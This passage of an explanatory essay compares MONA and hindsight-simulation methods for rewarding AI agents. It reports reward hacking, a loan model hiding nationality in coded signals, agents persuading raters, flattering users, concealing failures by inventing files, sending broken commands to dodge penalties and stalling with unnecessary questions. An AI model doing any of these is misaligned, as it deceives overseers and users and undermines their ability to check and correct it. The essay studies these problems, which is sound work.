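The researchers then changed how they gave approval in the loan task. They had a fixed model make the loan decision from the summary and used the result as the approval, in place of an AI judge's assessment of the summary. The hidden signals came back, even though the training still rewarded only one step at a time. This is the clearest experimental evidence against basing approval on outcomes.

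These tests are even further from ordinary work than the shopping study. The two language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In one loan experiment, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still hid the information, so the penalty for mentioning nationality can't fully explain why.

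MONA also has a drawback, because an overseer can't reward a good idea they don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. In January 2025, they didn't recommend the method for the systems available at the time, because they thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes where they were used too low, to need it. That reasoning is harder to accept after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

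The overseer's estimates don't have to be perfect. In the grid game, even very noisy approval could produce good play without hacking if the agent was trained to look a suitable number of steps ahead. In practice, a developer might train a model to imitate an overseer's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this in the same game by replacing exact approval with learned classifiers.

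### Where the two approaches conflict

Farquhar and colleagues cite the work on hindsight simulation but disagree with it. They accept that hindsight simulation addresses a single-step problem but argue that rewarding outcomes encourages multi-step hacks. They would instead keep relying on raters' foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving raters better tools for checking outputs.

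MONA doesn't solve the problem that hindsight simulation was designed for. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a human rater believe its action will turn out well. Each method therefore fails where the other helps:

| What the agent does | Rater judges by foresight | Rater judges by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that 4,000 records are duplicates | Rewards the claim if it is convincing | Penalises it if the missing invoices appear |
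| Switches off the alerts and then deletes the records | Gives no reward for switching off the alerts unless there seems to be a good reason | Rewards both steps if nobody complains |

The conflict is greatest over the person or program that acts on the AI's words. In hindsight simulation, a customer reads the chatbot's advice and buys something, while in the loan experiment, a fixed model read the summary and made a decision. In both, the AI's rating or reward depended on the result. Hiding the conversation from the world model prevents the chatbot from distorting the simulated result, but the chatbot can still steer the customer in ways the rater can't see. That may be harmless if the customer ends up with a good television, but in the loan task, steering the decision meant discrimination.

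Neither experiment tested the other side's main concern. The shopping chatbots could not tamper with anything over several steps, and the MONA experiments used automatic judges instead of people who could be persuaded. For now, the evidence favours hindsight for single answers whose results are easy to check. The case for foresight is stronger when an agent takes many steps and can interfere with the records that show whether it did harm.

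A company could teach its reviewers with the outcomes of past cases and then train the AI on their forecasts for new ones. No action would be rewarded for its own outcome, which meets MONA's condition, and the reviewers might be harder to fool. But some of the risk would remain, because reviewers who never find out about hidden harm will come to believe that the actions behind it are safe and approve more of them. The AI would then get more reward for those actions, although the effect would be slower and would depend on the reviewers finding the actions reasonable. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

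### Rewarding what is easy to approve

Some developers already train models on approvals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on whether customers accept or reject the suggested code. That model handles more than 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version in which pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance. Doing something else, or not pressing Tab within ten seconds, counts as rejection. A programmer who accepts a suggestion without reading it therefore gives the same reward as one who checks every line.

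This is where the warning from Mitchell and colleagues about tired reviewers' quick approvals applies. In their August 2026 paper, they describe a loop: training on those approvals produces more outputs that are confident and easy to skim, and reviewers then scrutinise even less. Evidence supports several parts of this argument:

- Users of AI agents report approval fatigue, and research on automation has documented automation bias.
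- Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, although those models validate people more often than other humans would.
- Agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by inventing files they couldn't find.

The idea that training on tired reviewers' approvals produces a model that exploits tiredness is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential", and they don't report an experiment comparing a model trained on alert reviewers' decisions with one trained on tired reviewers' decisions. The shopping study makes the conjecture more plausible, because training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while making the advice worse. But the simulated raters in that study didn't know how the purchases would turn out, and they weren't tired, so approval may become a bad reward even when reviewers are alert.

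The example company shows how the problem could go unnoticed. As in an earlier calculation, suppose that 50 of its 200 harmful outputs a month look harmless, and that reviewers approve 90% of those but only 10% of the other 150, which makes 60 misses. If the developer rewards approval, it also rewards making harmful outputs look harmless. Suppose training doesn't change how many outputs are harmful but raises the number of harmful outputs that look harmless from 50 to 100. Misses would then rise from 60 to 100 (90 + 10), while the approval rate would increase from 93.7% to 94.1%. The developer might take the higher approval rate as a sign that the model had improved.

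Correcting the training data with known outcomes would help only partly. At the end of the month, the company knows about 12 of its 60 misses. If it relabels those 12 as failures, the other 48 will still count as successes. In the earlier example, 48% of severe misses but only 6% of minor ones were visible after a month, so training would penalise the model much more reliably for severe harm. That is reasonable in itself, but the same training would also favour outputs whose harm people don't report, however serious it is.

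Rejections have the opposite problem, because 490 of the company's 630 monthly rejections are false alarms. A model trained on them would mostly learn to avoid whatever makes reviewers suspicious. The company could reduce this problem by training on a random sample of rejections that specialists have judged again.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of review quality before using them for training. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. This pattern would be a warning but not proof, because reviewers might also tire during long, routine tasks where the agent had good reason to be brief.

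### Training on delayed outcomes

Several recent projects train models on delayed results instead of approvals, although none of them uses harm reported after human review.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put AI buyers in charge of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. They found early on that training a model on daily scores for restocking individual items raised those scores but lowered profit over the full 90 days. Purchases on different days drew on the same cash, and stock bought one day could spoil later. A short-term rating can therefore be misleading even when the AI isn't trying to persuade anyone.

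They then restarted saved simulations from a morning late in the period and let the model finish each one four times. An attempt earned a reward only if its final profit beat that of the original run. In a business it hadn't seen, the model became more consistent after training, withdrawing its promise to cover customers' missing deliveries 1.0 times per 90 days instead of 5.8. It still lost an average of $4,495, which was $1,489 less than before training, but the 95% range for this change runs from about $700 worse to $3,700 better, so the improvement may have been luck.

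Real outcomes are safer to use when the model can't influence them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model to forecast events such as elections and court decisions from news published before a cutoff date. Another AI model looked at later news and determined what had happened. The reward was

y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For an event that happened, a forecast of 80% earns −0.22 and a forecast of 20% earns −1.61, so the model loses most when it is confidently wrong.

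On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The starting score was poor, since forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25. But the trained model beat a version seven times its size, which scored 0.211. The researchers work for a company that offers a tool for generating this kind of training data. They trained the model only on events whose results were already known.

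The example company could train a program in the same way to forecast which approved outputs will do harm. This training would work less well once reviewers started using the forecasts, because they would reject the outputs forecast as most likely to do harm. The company would then again have to release or adjudicate a random sample of rejections.

Cursor trains its coding agent on how customers respond in everyday use, and can produce an improved version about every five hours. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the improved version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays in the code is closer to a real outcome than whether someone accepted it, but a harmful edit can also stay because nobody has noticed the fault.

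Cursor also found reward hacking. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, the agent learned to avoid penalties by sending broken commands to other software, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Penalising an agent for every harm traced to an approved action could also encourage unnecessary questions, because an agent that keeps asking them never takes an action that could be blamed for harm.
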